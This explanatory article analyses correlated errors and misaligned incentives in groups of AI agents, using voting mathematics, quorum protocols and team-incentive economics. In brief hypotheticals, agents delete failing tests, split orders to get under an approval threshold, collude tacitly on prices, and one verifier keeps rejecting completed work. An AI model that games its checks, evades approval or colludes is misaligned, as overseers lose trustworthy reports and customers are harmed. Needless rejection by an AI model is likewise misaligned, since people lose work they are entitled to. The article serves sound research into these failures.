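# Shared errors and misaligned incentives in groups of AI agents

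## What a group of AI agents is, and two ways it can fail as a group

An AI agent is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word) with a task, a set of tools and some freedom to act over many steps. It drafts a plan, takes an action such as running a program or searching the web, reads the result, and repeats the process. Agents form a group when someone combines their outputs or when their actions affect one another. Companies and researchers use such groups to write software, search for information, trade, and check other agents' work. A group can fail in ways that its members do not when they work alone. Two such failures are shared error, where many agents make the same mistake at once, and incentive misalignment, where each agent follows a role, a score or a client's interest and the combined result does not serve the group's purpose.

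### A software team of four agents

Suppose a bakery pays its night staff by the hour and wants a program that turns clock-in and clock-out times into wages. It gives the job to four AI agents that all run on the same model. A planner splits the work between two coders. The first coder writes the function that calculates the hours worked, and the second writes the payslip code and a set of automatic tests. A reviewer reads the finished code, runs the tests, and approves the work or sends it back.

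The bakery is invented, but the arrangement is fairly ordinary. *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, documentation from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes several instances of the company's coding agent working as a team with shared tasks, messages and central management. The feature is experimental and off by default. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes agents that share the upkeep of a codebase. They sort feedback, plan, write code and review changes, while people set the goals and look over the output.

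These four agents are distinct even though they share one model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) characterises an agent by its model, its role (the part of its instructions that sets out its responsibilities), its tools, its connections to other agents, and its first task. In the paper's set-up, each agent also has its own conversation history, or context, and cannot see another agent's reasoning. Agents communicate only through messages or shared files.

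Copies are agents that run on the same model and differ only in prompt, context or chance. (A model picks each word with some randomness, so the same prompt can yield different answers.) Specialised agents have different roles or subtasks, whether or not they run on the same model. The bakery's four agents are both copies and specialised, which is easy to forget because a role makes an agent look like a different person. Telling an agent to be a meticulous reviewer changes its prompt but not the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds.

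In orchestration, a planner, or orchestrator, splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, that the specialists under an orchestrator generally do not see the full task, so a bad split harms all the work that depends on it. In groups without a planner, agents may talk freely and assemble an answer together, or each may have a lasting job, such as personnel or finance, and deal with the others when their work overlaps.

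Groups of agents check their work mainly by voting and by review, both described in Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026). In voting, several agents answer the same question, and a rule, often majority vote, combines their answers into one. If the bakery's tests fail, the planner might ask both coders and the reviewer separately where the fault lies and accept the answer that two of the three give. In review, one agent produces something and another judges it, and the first revises it until the judge approves or they reach a limit on the number of rounds. Both methods depend on the agents making different mistakes.

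Agents can also form a group without exchanging messages. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count any channel through which one agent affects another as a link, including a file that both can edit. By that definition, two shops' pricing agents form a group even if they only read each other's prices.

### Shared error and its four channels

On the last Sunday of October, clocks in most of Europe go back an hour during the night, so a shift from 22:00 to 06:00 lasts nine hours. The first coder's function subtracts one clock time from the other and calculates pay for eight. The second coder's tests contain the same subtraction, so they pass, and the reviewer reads both the function and the tests and approves them.

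That is a shared error, which means that several agents make the same mistake more often than they would if their mistakes were independent. The comparison with independent mistakes matters because two students who have never met will sometimes give the same wrong answer to a hard question. A common cause is a single factor that makes several agents wrong at once. Errors become shared through four channels, and a patient seeking a second opinion could encounter any of them.

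- The same model weights: copies have the same gaps and the same false associations, so an input that misleads one tends to mislead all. The patient asks the same doctor again on Tuesday and counts it as a second opinion.
- Different models with overlapping training: two developers' models can learn the same misconception from the same text. The patient sees two doctors who both studied from one outdated textbook.
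- The same documents, tools or prompts: agents that would otherwise judge differently work from one false input. Two good doctors read a blood result that the laboratory has mislabelled.
- Agents copying one another: one agent's answer becomes another's. The second doctor opens the file, sees the first diagnosis, and signs under it.

The second channel is the least obvious. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues list some things that separately built models share: web archives such as Common Crawl in their training data, similar architectures, and similar methods of tuning a model to human ratings. Different brand names are therefore weak evidence that two models make different mistakes.

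Copying differs from the other three because it requires contact between agents. It can also start with a single agent's mistake, without any common cause. It happens through conformity, the tendency of an agent to adopt the answer most of its peers give, whatever its own evidence. Following a majority is often sensible, since ten competent people who looked separately and agree are worth listening to. But an agent in a group usually cannot tell whether nine peers looked separately or eight of them followed the first.

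Reid and colleagues, in the 2026 report, use a coarser division between a structural pathway to false consensus (shared model, training or prompt) and a dynamic one (conformity). The finer division is useful because the channels need different repairs. Adding a second model does not correct a wrong pay table in the shared folder. Hiding the answers until everyone has voted stops copying during the vote but leaves the other three channels open. It is also hard to tell from the output which channel caused an error. If the planner had written "a night shift is eight hours" into both coders' instructions, the payslips would show the same missing hour, and the error could be traced to the prompt only by checking the record of who received what.

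### Incentive misalignment and its three cases

The second kind of failure is incentive misalignment, a gap between what an agent's role, score or principal rewards and what the whole group is meant to achieve. A principal is the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. The clock example had no such gap, because every agent was trying to get the wages right. With misaligned incentives, the group can fail even when each agent does its own job correctly. This can happen without any agent wanting anything, because an agent's instructions or training can favour one output over another.

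Sometimes the target was wrong from the start. A proxy is a measurable target that stands in for what the designer wants, and the bakery's proxy is "all tests pass". A coder can meet it by getting the wages right or by deleting the test that fails, and the score is the same either way. Proxies that each look harmless can also do damage together. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical retailer with two agents, one scored on having goods in stock when customers order and the other on how little money is tied up in unsold goods. The first agent piles up stock, and the second delays its orders. The first then marks every order critical, and the second responds by requiring the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000. The first then splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts, among other losses.

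In the second case, the overall goal is sound, but after delegation an agent puts its subtask ahead of that goal. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier in a search system that keeps rejecting answers which already satisfy the task, because it gives too much weight to its own goal of accepting only answers that are beyond doubt. The searchers have to keep searching, and the system can end up failing a task it had already completed. In the bakery example, the same failure would occur if a reviewer returned the payslip for the sixth time over the wording of a comment while the staff waited to be paid.

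The same failure can also take the form of inaction. The second coder may notice that a night-shift total looks an hour short but leave it alone because the first coder is responsible for the hours module. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, in which an agent that would have stepped in when working alone lets harm happen when it has teammates. They add that staying within an assignment can be sensible, since agents that go beyond their instructions can also cause harm. The fault may then lie less with the coder than with a division of work that made nobody responsible for checking the combined result.

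In the third case, the agents serve different principals. Suppose half the night staff come from an agency, whose agent submits their hours to the bakery's agent. Both agents want the shifts filled and the invoice settled, but the agency's agent does better when the bill is higher, at the bakery's expense. Researchers call this mixture of shared and conflicting interests mixed-motive. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) stress in *Even More Deception* that objectives in such settings may be hidden as well as conflicting. Unlike the other two cases, this one also raises the question of whose purpose counts as the group's. For a marketplace, one plausible answer is trade at competitive prices, but somebody has to choose that purpose before anyone can say there is a gap.

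Only some of these cases are objective drift, in which the gap widens over time through delegation, interaction or further training. The over-strict verifier is one example, and so is a group whose working interpretation of its task moves, round by round, away from what the principal meant. The "all tests pass" rule is not drift, because anyone who read it on the first day could have found the loophole. Calling it drift leads people to look for later changes when the fault is in the specification.

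The literature uses "drift" more loosely. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) uses "agentic alignment drift" for cases where agents that each pass an audit alone come to collude by interacting. One form is tacit collusion, where sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. The sellers' pricing does drift in such a case, but if each seller's agent was instructed to raise its owner's profit, that goal conflicted with the buyers' interest from the start.

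### Why tests of single agents miss both

If three agents each get ten questions wrong out of a hundred, a majority vote among them will miss ten questions if they all miss the same ten, and none if no two of them miss the same question. Their individual scores are identical in both cases, so a tester can't use those scores to tell which group is which. Comparing their answers question by question would reveal overlapping errors caused by shared weights or shared training. It would reveal errors caused by a bad document only if the test used that document, and it could never reveal copying, since agents tested alone have nobody to copy.

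Testing an agent alone misses incentive misalignment for a different reason, which is that the test removes the conditions under which it arises. The agent has the whole task, so it can't neglect the rest to focus on a subtask or leave the awkward part to another agent, and it doesn't have to deal with an agent acting for another party. Reid and colleagues write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) describes it as natural to expect that agents that each follow safety guidelines will hold one another to them through deliberation and mutual review, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

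Testing a whole group is harder than testing its members, which partly explains why people test the members instead. Reid and colleagues list the obstacles in their 2026 report: the possible states multiply with each added agent, identical starts lead to different outcomes so testers must repeat every run, and the agents and the links between them may change once the system is in use. Anthropic recommends measuring a single-agent baseline, the result of one agent doing the whole task alone, before building anything larger, because without it nobody can tell whether the group helps.

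### How each failure makes the other worse

Suppose the bakery scores its coders on how often the reviewer approves their work at the first attempt, and later trains them on that score. Training tends to remove the mistakes that the reviewer catches, because they lower the score, but it leaves the mistakes that the reviewer shares. After enough training, the remaining errors are mostly ones the reviewer misses. Approvals rise, but each one is weaker evidence that the work is correct. Reid and colleagues warn that when a language model grades other agents, its errors may already match theirs, and training them on its verdicts adds pressure to exploit its weaknesses.

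Voting has a similar problem if agents earn credit for agreeing. Each agent then does best by predicting what the others will answer, so three votes may hold little more information than one.

Each kind of failure can also contribute to the other. "Approved by the reviewer" would be a decent proxy for correct wages if the reviewer's mistakes were independent of the other agents' mistakes, but a shared blind spot makes it unreliable. A bad scoring rule pasted into every agent's prompt is a common cause of error that pushes all of them the same way.

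Conflicting interests can also be useful. The bakery's agent has an incentive to look for surplus hours in the agency's bill, and human organisations use much the same reasoning when they have one person request a payment and another approve it. A designer who removed every difference of interest from a group might also remove some of its best checks.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Researchers use two numbers to measure how much agents' errors overlap. The pairwise error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two agents' errors are associated. It is 0 when the errors are uncorrelated and 1 when the agents are wrong on exactly the same questions. The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of questions that every agent in the group gets wrong, so voting cannot produce the right answer. Experimenters often use a hidden-profile task to test whether a group pools what its members know. In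 this task, the group makes a decision in which the facts shared by all members favour the wrong option and facts held by single members favour the right one.

| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | What follows if errors overlap by a given amount, or if rewards take a given form? | Whether real agents meet the assumptions |
| Measurement | How often do particular models go wrong together on the same questions? | Why they do, and whether the figure holds for other tasks |
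| Experiment | Does a change in who sees what, who does what or who gains what alter the group's result? | Whether a small, artificial task resembles real work |
| Investigation of a real failure | What happened, in what order, and through which channel? | How common such failures are |
| Test of a remedy | Does the group fail less often with the change than without it, and how does it compare with the single-agent baseline? | Whether the gain survives new models and agents that adapt |

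## Probability theory: when many agents are wrong together

The usual argument for letting agents vote comes from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns majority votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and its two premises are competence and independence. Competence means that each voter has the same probability of being right, and that this probability is above one half. Independence means that whether one voter is right does not change the chance that another is. If both premises hold, adding two voters to a group of odd size always makes the majority more likely to be right, and the probability that it is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

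Two new voters can overturn a majority verdict only when the margin is one vote. In that case, we can treat the last voter as having decided the verdict. If every voter is right 95% of the time, the last voter is wrong and both newcomers are right with probability 0.05 × 0.95², or 4.5%. The last voter is right and both newcomers are wrong with probability 0.95 × 0.05², or 0.24%. The newcomers therefore correct a wrong verdict 19 times as often as they overturn a right one. If voters are right less than half the time, newcomers overturn right verdicts more often than they correct wrong ones, and the best group is a single voter.

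### Eleven agents, with and without independence

Suppose the bakery asks 11 agents whether a payslip is correct and accepts the majority's verdict. Each agent misjudges 5% of payslips. The group's verdict is wrong when at least six agents misjudge the same payslip.

If the errors are independent, the chance that six particular agents are wrong and the other five right is 0.05⁶ × 0.95⁵, or about 12 in a billion. There are 462 ways to pick the six, so the chance that exactly six are wrong is about 5.6 in a million. Including the cases where seven or more are wrong raises the chance of a wrong majority to 5.8 in a million, compared with 50,000 in a million for a single agent. Nearly all of the improvement comes from raising 0.05 to the sixth power, which is valid only if the errors are independent.

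A simple way to relax the premise is a mixture model. With probability ρ the agents share one outcome, so that all are right or all are wrong, and with probability 1 − ρ they err independently. Writing p for the error rate of one agent and P for that of the group under independence, the group's error rate is

(1 − ρ) · P + ρ · p.

The ρ in this formula is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. At ρ = 0.3 the rate is 0.7 × 0.0000058 + 0.3 × 0.05, which is 1.5%. That is lower than one agent's 5% but about 2,600 times the rate under independence.

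| Agents | Wrong verdicts per million, independent errors | Wrong verdicts per million, ρ = 0.3 | Effective votes, ρ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 1 |
| 3 | 7,250 | 20,075 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1,158 | 15,811 | 2.27 |
| 11 | 5.8 | 15,004 | 2.75 |
| 101 | practically 0 | 15,000 | 3.26 |

Going from 5 agents to 11 removes 99.5% of the remaining errors if the agents err independently, but only about 5% in the mixture. Adding agents cannot bring the mixture's error rate below ρ · p, because all the agents are wrong together in that share of votes.

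The last column is the effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), which is the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance as the average of n correlated ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives the classical result that the average of n estimates with pairwise correlation ρ has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), where σ² is the variance of a single estimate. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. For 11 agents at ρ = 0.3, the effective number is 2.75, and it stays below 1/ρ, here 3.33, however many agents are added.

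Putting the effective number of votes into Condorcet's theorem does not give the correct error rate for correlated agents. A majority of three independent agents is wrong 0.7% of the time, but a majority of the 11 correlated agents, which have 2.75 effective votes, is wrong twice as often. The effective number describes only how much the average vote fluctuates, and that variance does not determine how often six or more agents are wrong together, which is when the majority is wrong.

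### A published reliability claim

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) use this mixture in *The Six Sigma Agent* to argue that voting tolerates high correlation. They propose splitting business tasks such as checking invoices into small steps, having several language models do each step, and keeping the answer that most of them give. Their target is 3.4 errors per million, a manufacturing standard from Motorola. They derive the same formula as an upper bound on the group's error and conclude that, with 11 agents each wrong 5% of the time, the system can meet the target at correlations up to about 0.99.

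At a correlation of 0.99, the 11 agents behave almost like a single agent. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.05, or 49,500 errors per million, which is more than 14,000 times the target.

The slip is in the algebra. With T for the target, the bound meets it when (1 − ρ)P + ρp ≤ T, and solving for ρ gives

ρ ≤ (T − P) / (p − P).

Patel and colleagues print (p − T) / (p − P) instead. The two expressions add up to 1, so the printed one is the share of cases in which the agents must be independent, but the paper treats it as the share in which they may fail together. For 13 agents, P is 1.03 per million and the corrected limit is about 0.00005, or one shared outcome in 21,000 cases. For 11 agents, P is 5.8 per million, which already exceeds the target, so no correlation is low enough. The printed formula gives a value slightly above 1 for 11 agents, which is impossible for a correlation. The paper's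 own list of minimum group sizes gives 13 agents, not 11, for an error rate of 5%.

A narrower definition of failure would not rescue the claim. In their proof for independent errors, Patel and colleagues count the system as failed when a majority of the answers are wrong and the wrong answers agree with one another. Scattered wrong answers would then do less harm. But their bound leaves out the agreement condition and counts every shared error as a failure. Their procedure would not help either. When the answers scatter, it collects more of them up to a maximum and then has to choose from the largest cluster, which still gives a wrong answer if every agent is wrong.

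The mistake affects how the paper interprets its own data. It reports a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families and describes this as well below the tolerance threshold. Under the paper's bound, a correlation of 0.08 allows 4,000 errors per million, but the paper reports 3.4 per million from its tests. Both figures can be right only if those models' errors overlap in a less harmful pattern than the mixture, and the bound gives no reason to expect that. The paper concedes that voting cannot correct a bias that all the agents share. Its main safeguard, calling in up to 13 agents when a vote is contested, has the same limit, since a shared error produces an uncontested vote.

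### Hard questions alone make errors coincide

The mixture does not explain why agents would share an outcome. Shared weights, overlapping training, common documents and copying are possible reasons, but errors can overlap without any of them.

Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1980s with N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program from one specification and the finished versions run side by side and vote. They hoped that teams who never met would make unrelated mistakes. In *The Honest Quorum Problem*, a paper on voting protocols for AI agents, He and Yu (2026) cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986) that challenged this hope by showing that separately produced versions can fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already worked out one reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others for every team.

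For example, suppose one payslip in ten is hard, perhaps because the shift crosses a clock change. Each agent gets 41% of the hard payslips wrong and 1% of the easy ones, for an overall error rate of 5%. On any given payslip, the agents err independently. They share no model or documents and never see one another's answers.

Two agents are then both wrong about 0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² = 1.69% of payslips, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent across all payslips. The correlation is 0.30, the same as in the mixture, and the majority of 11 agents is wrong 2.7% of the time. In general, the chance that two such agents both fail is p² plus the variance of the difficulty across inputs, so it equals p² only if every input is equally hard.

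Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that two premises of Condorcet's theorem, competence and independence, are in fundamental tension. In the example, if the payslip is fixed, the agents are independent, but nothing guarantees that they are right more than half the time on that payslip. Averaged over all payslips, they are right well over half the time, but their errors are correlated. They conclude that larger groups are still more reliable, but that the claim that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified premises.

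The modest claim holds here only because each agent is wrong about 41% of the hard payslips, which is less than half. With 101 agents, the majority's error rate drops to about 0.3%. If each agent had been wrong about 60% of the hard payslips, adding votes would have made the majority more likely to be wrong about them. Whether adding agents helps therefore depends on whether each agent is wrong about less or more than half of the hard cases, and an average error rate of 5% is compatible with either.

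### Why pairwise correlation does not fix the all-wrong rate

The mixture and the hard payslips have the same individual error rate and the same pairwise correlation, but all 11 agents are wrong together in 1.5% of cases in the mixture and in only about 5.5 cases in a million (0.1 × 0.41¹¹) with the hard payslips. So pairwise figures don't determine how often all the agents are wrong together, and Chen identifies the missing information using only three agents.

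Agents A, B and C are each wrong half the time, and the errors of any two are independent. The four combinations of right and wrong for A and B are therefore equally likely. These conditions don't determine how C's errors depend on A's and B's jointly.

| A | B | C, if wrong only when A and B differ | C, if wrong only when A and B match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | right | right | wrong |
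| right | wrong | wrong | right |
| wrong | right | wrong | right |
| wrong | wrong | right | wrong |

In both versions, C is wrong in two of the four rows, and knowing only A's result or only B's gives no hint about C's. Every pair of agents has zero correlation, even though C's result depends on A's and B's together. The chance that all three are wrong is zero if C errs when A and B differ, 1/4 if C errs when they match, and 1/8 if C tosses a coin of its own.

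A majority vote does worse in the case with the lower all-wrong rate. When C errs only where A and B differ, the three agents never all fail together, but at least two are wrong in three of the four rows, so the vote fails 75% of the time. When C errs only where A and B match, the vote fails 25% of the time. A group can therefore do well on the all-wrong rate, β, and badly on the error rate of a majority vote, or the reverse.

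The same freedom exists among the 11 agents. Each row below has an individual error rate of 5% and a pairwise correlation of 0.30, and so 2.75 effective votes.

| How the errors overlap | Majority wrong | All 11 wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All agents share one outcome 30% of the time | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| One payslip in ten is hard | 2.7% | 0.0006% |
| Errors come in sixes or singly | 6.1% | 0 |
| Errors come in fives or singly | 0 | 0 |

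The last two rows are contrived, and real agents are unlikely to behave in either way. In the row of sixes, exactly six agents, drawn at random each time, are wrong on 6.1% of the payslips, exactly one is wrong on 18.2%, and none is wrong on the rest. In the row of fives, exactly five are wrong on 9.2% and exactly one on 8.9%. The row of sixes is enough to refute the mixture formula as a general bound, which is how Patel and colleagues state it. Under the formula, a group with this correlation would give at most 1.5% wrong verdicts, but this group gives 6.1%, a higher rate than a single agent has working alone.

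Chen shows that the problem grows with the size of the group. He compares two models of shared error that match the same pairwise data. In a common-shock model, all agents get a fraction π of questions wrong, and on the rest each agent errs independently with probability α₀. The all-wrong rate for m agents is π + (1 − π)α₀ᵐ, which never falls below π. Fitting the payslip example's error rate of 5% and correlation of 0.3 gives π = 1.55% and α₀ = 3.5%. The other model is a Gaussian copula, in which a shared factor makes all the agents more or less likely to fail but always leaves each some chance of success. Its all-wrong rate falls towards zero as the group grows.

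The two models give the same all-wrong rate for two agents, but the ratio between their rates grows without limit as the group grows. An estimate extrapolated from pairwise correlations with the smoother model can therefore be about right for three agents and badly wrong for fifty. Counting how often all the agents fail together avoids this error.

### The ceiling on choosing among answers

That count also limits how accurate any method of choosing among answers can be. Many systems, such as majority votes, routers and cascades, return an answer that some member gave. A router decides which model should get each question. A cascade asks a cheap model first and passes the question to a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence is low. Chen shows that no system that returns a member's answer can be right more often than 1 − β.

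On a fraction β of the questions, every member's answer is wrong. The system returns one of its members' answers, so it gets all of these questions wrong, whatever rule it uses to choose and however much information it has about its members. Its accuracy is therefore at most 1 − β. A hypothetical chooser that always picks a correct answer when there is one would reach exactly 1 − β, so no lower ceiling holds for every system of this kind.

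The most that a group can gain over its best single member by choosing among its members' answers is that member's error rate minus β. In the mixture example, a single agent is wrong 5% of the time and β is 1.5%, so the possible gain is 3.5 percentage points. A plain majority vote already achieves practically all of that, so a more sophisticated voting rule could add almost nothing. In the row of sixes, the ceiling on accuracy is 100% and the majority reaches 93.9%, so a better rule could in principle help a great deal if we knew how to tell which agents to trust on each payslip.

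A high ceiling does not guarantee that a group will be accurate. Agents A, B and C have a ceiling of 100% when they never all fail together, but in that case their majority is right only a quarter of the time. Chen credits the ceiling to earlier work on combining classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. He extends it to every policy that selects among members' answers, including debates that end in one of those answers, and gives it a practical use. Before building a router, a buyer can give the same questions to all the candidate models, count how often they all fail at once, and compute a statistical limit on the possible gain.

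The proof assumes that the system returns an answer given by one of its members. If a twelfth agent reads the 11 verdicts, recalculates the pay from the clock times and reaches its own verdict, the β of the original 11 no longer limits the system. The twelfth agent is in effect a new member, so the relevant β is that of all 12. This β is lower only if the twelfth agent is sometimes right when the other 11 are all wrong. That requires different information or a different method, because another vote over 11 wrong answers cannot produce a correct one.

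### Protocols that trust honest nodes

Computer scientists have long built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and their methods can seem to suit groups of agents. In Byzantine fault tolerance, several computers, called nodes, must agree on one sequence of decisions even if some of them crash, send false messages or act together to mislead the others. Classically, a group needs at least 3f + 1 nodes to withstand f faulty ones. A group of 11 can withstand three if each decision needs eight signatures. Any two sets of eight nodes share at least five members, and at most three of those can be faulty. For two conflicting decisions to pass, at least two correct nodes would have to sign both, which correct nodes do not do.

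The guarantee is that the honest nodes agree. They are also right if each one runs the correct program and so computes the correct result. Assuming this is harmless for ordinary software, but the assumption fails when the nodes are language models judging whether an action is acceptable. He and Yu give the example of a request to let a software account change a live system that it could previously only inspect. Several agents review the request. Each one identifies itself properly, answers in time, signs one verdict and sticks to it. They approve the request, and the change breaks a rule meant to keep parts of the system apart.

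He and Yu call this the Honest Quorum Problem. A quorum is the number of signatures that a decision needs, and "honest" means only that a node follows the protocol. They prove that agreement does not guarantee correctness by constructing a case in which no nodes are faulty, but enough honest ones endorse the same invalid action to form a quorum. The action passes every check in the protocol, and the number of faulty nodes the protocol can tolerate is irrelevant because there are none.

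A stricter counting rule does not solve the problem. Any usable rule must accept some pattern of signatures and verdicts, and that same pattern can arise whether or not the action is valid. A rule based only on the pattern therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. He and Yu conclude that a guarantee of correctness needs something besides agreement. This can be a definite test of validity, a trusted verifier, evidence with its own independent justification, or a justified limit on how many honest nodes will endorse the same mistake.

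They base their own thresholds on that last option. Let e be a number of honest endorsements that an invalid action exceeds with probability at most δ, a small risk that the designer accepts. The quorum must then be larger than f + e. In the mixture example, suppose none of the 11 agents is malicious, each endorses 5% of invalid actions, and ρ = 0.3. More than three agents endorse an invalid action 1.6% of the time, so a designer who accepts a 2% risk can set e at 3, and an ordinary majority of six is a large enough quorum. A designer who accepts only 1% has to set e at 11, because all the agents fail together 1.5% of the time. The quorum would then have to be 12, which the 11 agents could not reach even if they were unanimous.

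High quorums also cause valid actions to fail when a few agents wrongly reject them or do not answer in time. He and Yu therefore keep a separate allowance for missing support. Adding copies of a model does not resolve the conflict between blocking invalid actions and letting valid ones through. If some event makes every copy endorse the same invalid action, and the copies can fill a quorum by themselves, the chance of a wrong decision is at least the chance of that event, however many copies there are.

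The choice of fault model matters for the same reason. Patel and colleagues treat language models' errors as crash faults because the models are not trying to defeat the vote, and so require only 2f + 1 agents to withstand f errors. But a crashed node is silent, and in He and Yu's classification it never endorses anything false. A mistaken agent does, and it may do so together with others, since the absence of malice does not make their votes independent.

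### How much data the assumptions need

All of these results depend on how the errors overlap, and the numbers in the payslip examples only illustrate the arithmetic. Probability theory gives no reason to expect a correlation of 0.3 between language models' errors rather than 0.03 or 0.8, so researchers have to measure it in actual models.

An experimenter can use the theory to decide what to count and to estimate roughly how long the test will take. Pairwise correlation can be estimated with fairly few questions, because individual errors are common. Joint failures are rarer, so their rate takes more questions to estimate. If β is 1.5%, every agent will fail on about three questions in a test of 200, which is too few for a precise estimate. Confirming a very low error rate takes far more cases. To be 95% confident that a group makes fewer than 3.4 errors per million, a tester would need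 about 880,000 independent cases without a single wrong verdict. The tester can't avoid this work by multiplying small individual error rates together, because that assumes the independence that the test is meant to check.

Even a good estimate applies only to one group of agents doing one kind of work. He and Yu's limits depend on the models and their versions, the prompts, the tools, the sources of evidence and the mix of tasks. They add that an average over ordinary tasks may not hold when an opponent chooses the tasks, since an opponent who knows which rare case defeats every agent at once can submit it as often as they like.

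## Economic theory: when agents' rewards part from the group's purpose

Condorcet's theorem and related results assume that every member of a group is trying to get the right answer. Economists instead assume that each member maximizes its own payoff, and they ask how far the group then falls short of what it could have achieved. Their results are exact, but each one requires a payoff for every member, and it is not obvious that an AI agent has one.

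### Four workers and one shared output

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied people who produce something together when nobody can observe how hard each of them works. Only their total output is visible, so their pay can depend only on that.

In a simple example, four agents each choose an effort e at a cost of e²/2, and output is the sum of their efforts. The surplus is output minus total costs. A small increase in an agent's effort raises output by 1 per unit of effort and costs by e per unit, so the surplus is highest when every agent chooses e = 1. Output is then 4, total costs are 2, and the surplus is 2.

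If the agents split the output equally, each receives a quarter of what its own effort adds but still bears the whole cost of that effort, so it chooses e = 0.25. Output falls to 1, costs to 0.125, and the surplus to 0.875. Each agent ends up with about 0.22 instead of 0.5, so all four would prefer that everyone made full effort. But if one agent drops from full effort to 0.25 while the others stay at full effort, it saves 0.47 in effort costs and its share of the output falls by only 0.19. The other three lose 0.56 between them. The gap between the actual and possible surplus widens as the group grows. With n agents, each chooses e = 1/n, so ten agents reach a surplus of 0.95 out of a possible 5.

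A cleverer split does not help. By Holmstrom's theorem, no rule that always pays out exactly what the team produces can make full effort an equilibrium, meaning a state in which no agent gains by changing its effort alone. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes that fills gaps in the original proof, explains why. Suppose output is 0.1 short. Any one agent could have caused this by working at 0.9 instead of 1, which would have saved it 0.095. To deter this, the rule must cut that agent's pay by at least 0.095. Since nobody knows which agent it was, the rule must do the same to all four agents, for a total cut of at least 0.38. But a rule that pays out everything can cut total pay only by the missing 0.1.

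The solution is to let some of the money go to someone outside the team. Each agent could receive 0.9 if output reaches 4 and nothing otherwise. Full effort costs each agent 0.5, so each does best to work as long as the others do. The outsider keeps the remaining 0.4, or the whole output if the team falls short. Holmstrom took this as one reason why firms that partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships. However, if one agent's honest mistake brings output below 4, all four lose their pay. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to do nothing, because an agent working alone would need an effort of 4, at a cost of 8, to earn 0.9.

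The result also depends on agents' attitudes to risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, showed that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one agent when output is low, can sometimes get agents who dislike risk to make full effort without any money leaving the team.

### What effort costs an AI agent

An AI agent does not get tired, so effort counts against it only if someone has arranged for it to. The operator might set a budget of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and by which operators commonly pay), or use a role score under which time spent on another agent's problem counts for nothing. The closest match to e²/2 is a training reward that subtracts something for every extra step. If the operator pays the bill but neither the prompt nor the training reflects it, effort does not reduce the agent's own payoff. Maximising a quarter of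 the output is then the same as maximising all of it, so the free-riding disappears.

The theorem's other premise often fails too. A bakery can divide a month's profit only once, but a training reward is just a number, so a developer can credit every agent with the full team reward at no expense. Each agent then weighs a whole unit of output against its own cost and chooses e = 1. Holmstrom's impossibility result therefore applies to agents whose principals divide real money, but not to a group that one developer trains on a reward of the developer's choosing. That developer faces a learning problem instead.

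### Credit assignment and the difference reward

An agent that learns from a team reward has to work out how its own actions affected that reward, even though other agents cause most of the variation. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an early work on the subject, describes a simulation in which 168 agents each chose a night of the week, and predicts that any one of them would find the team reward hard to learn from. If 168 agents contribute independently and their contributions vary equally, each accounts for 1/168, or 0.6%, of the variation in the total.

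The standard repair is the difference reward. *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems* (2019) defines it as

Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ),

where G is the group's reward, z is what all the agents did, and z₋ᵢ is the same situation without agent i's contribution. The second term does not depend on what agent i does, so any change in its action moves Dᵢ and G by the same amount. *COSAC* (2026) uses the name factoredness for this kind of alignment: a change raises the agent's reward exactly when it raises the team's. The subtraction also removes much of the noise that the other agents create.

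Suppose two reviewers check the bakery's code, and the group scores 1 if at least one of them finds the fault. Under the difference reward, a reviewer that finds the fault gets 1 if the other missed it and 0 if the other found it too. This rewards the independence that voting needs. But when both find the fault, both get 0, because removing either one would not change the score, even though removing both would let the fault through.

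The second term is hard to compute because it is the result of something that did not happen. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that computing it requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can be reset, and that someone must also choose the default action that stands in for the missing agent. In an air traffic study by Tumer and Agogino, described in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026), computing it meant running the simulator once more for each agent. A method called COMA avoids these reruns by training a model to predict the group's return. It credits an agent with the predicted return for the action it took, minus the average predicted return over all the actions it might have taken, weighted by how likely each was. The credit is therefore only as accurate as the model's predictions.

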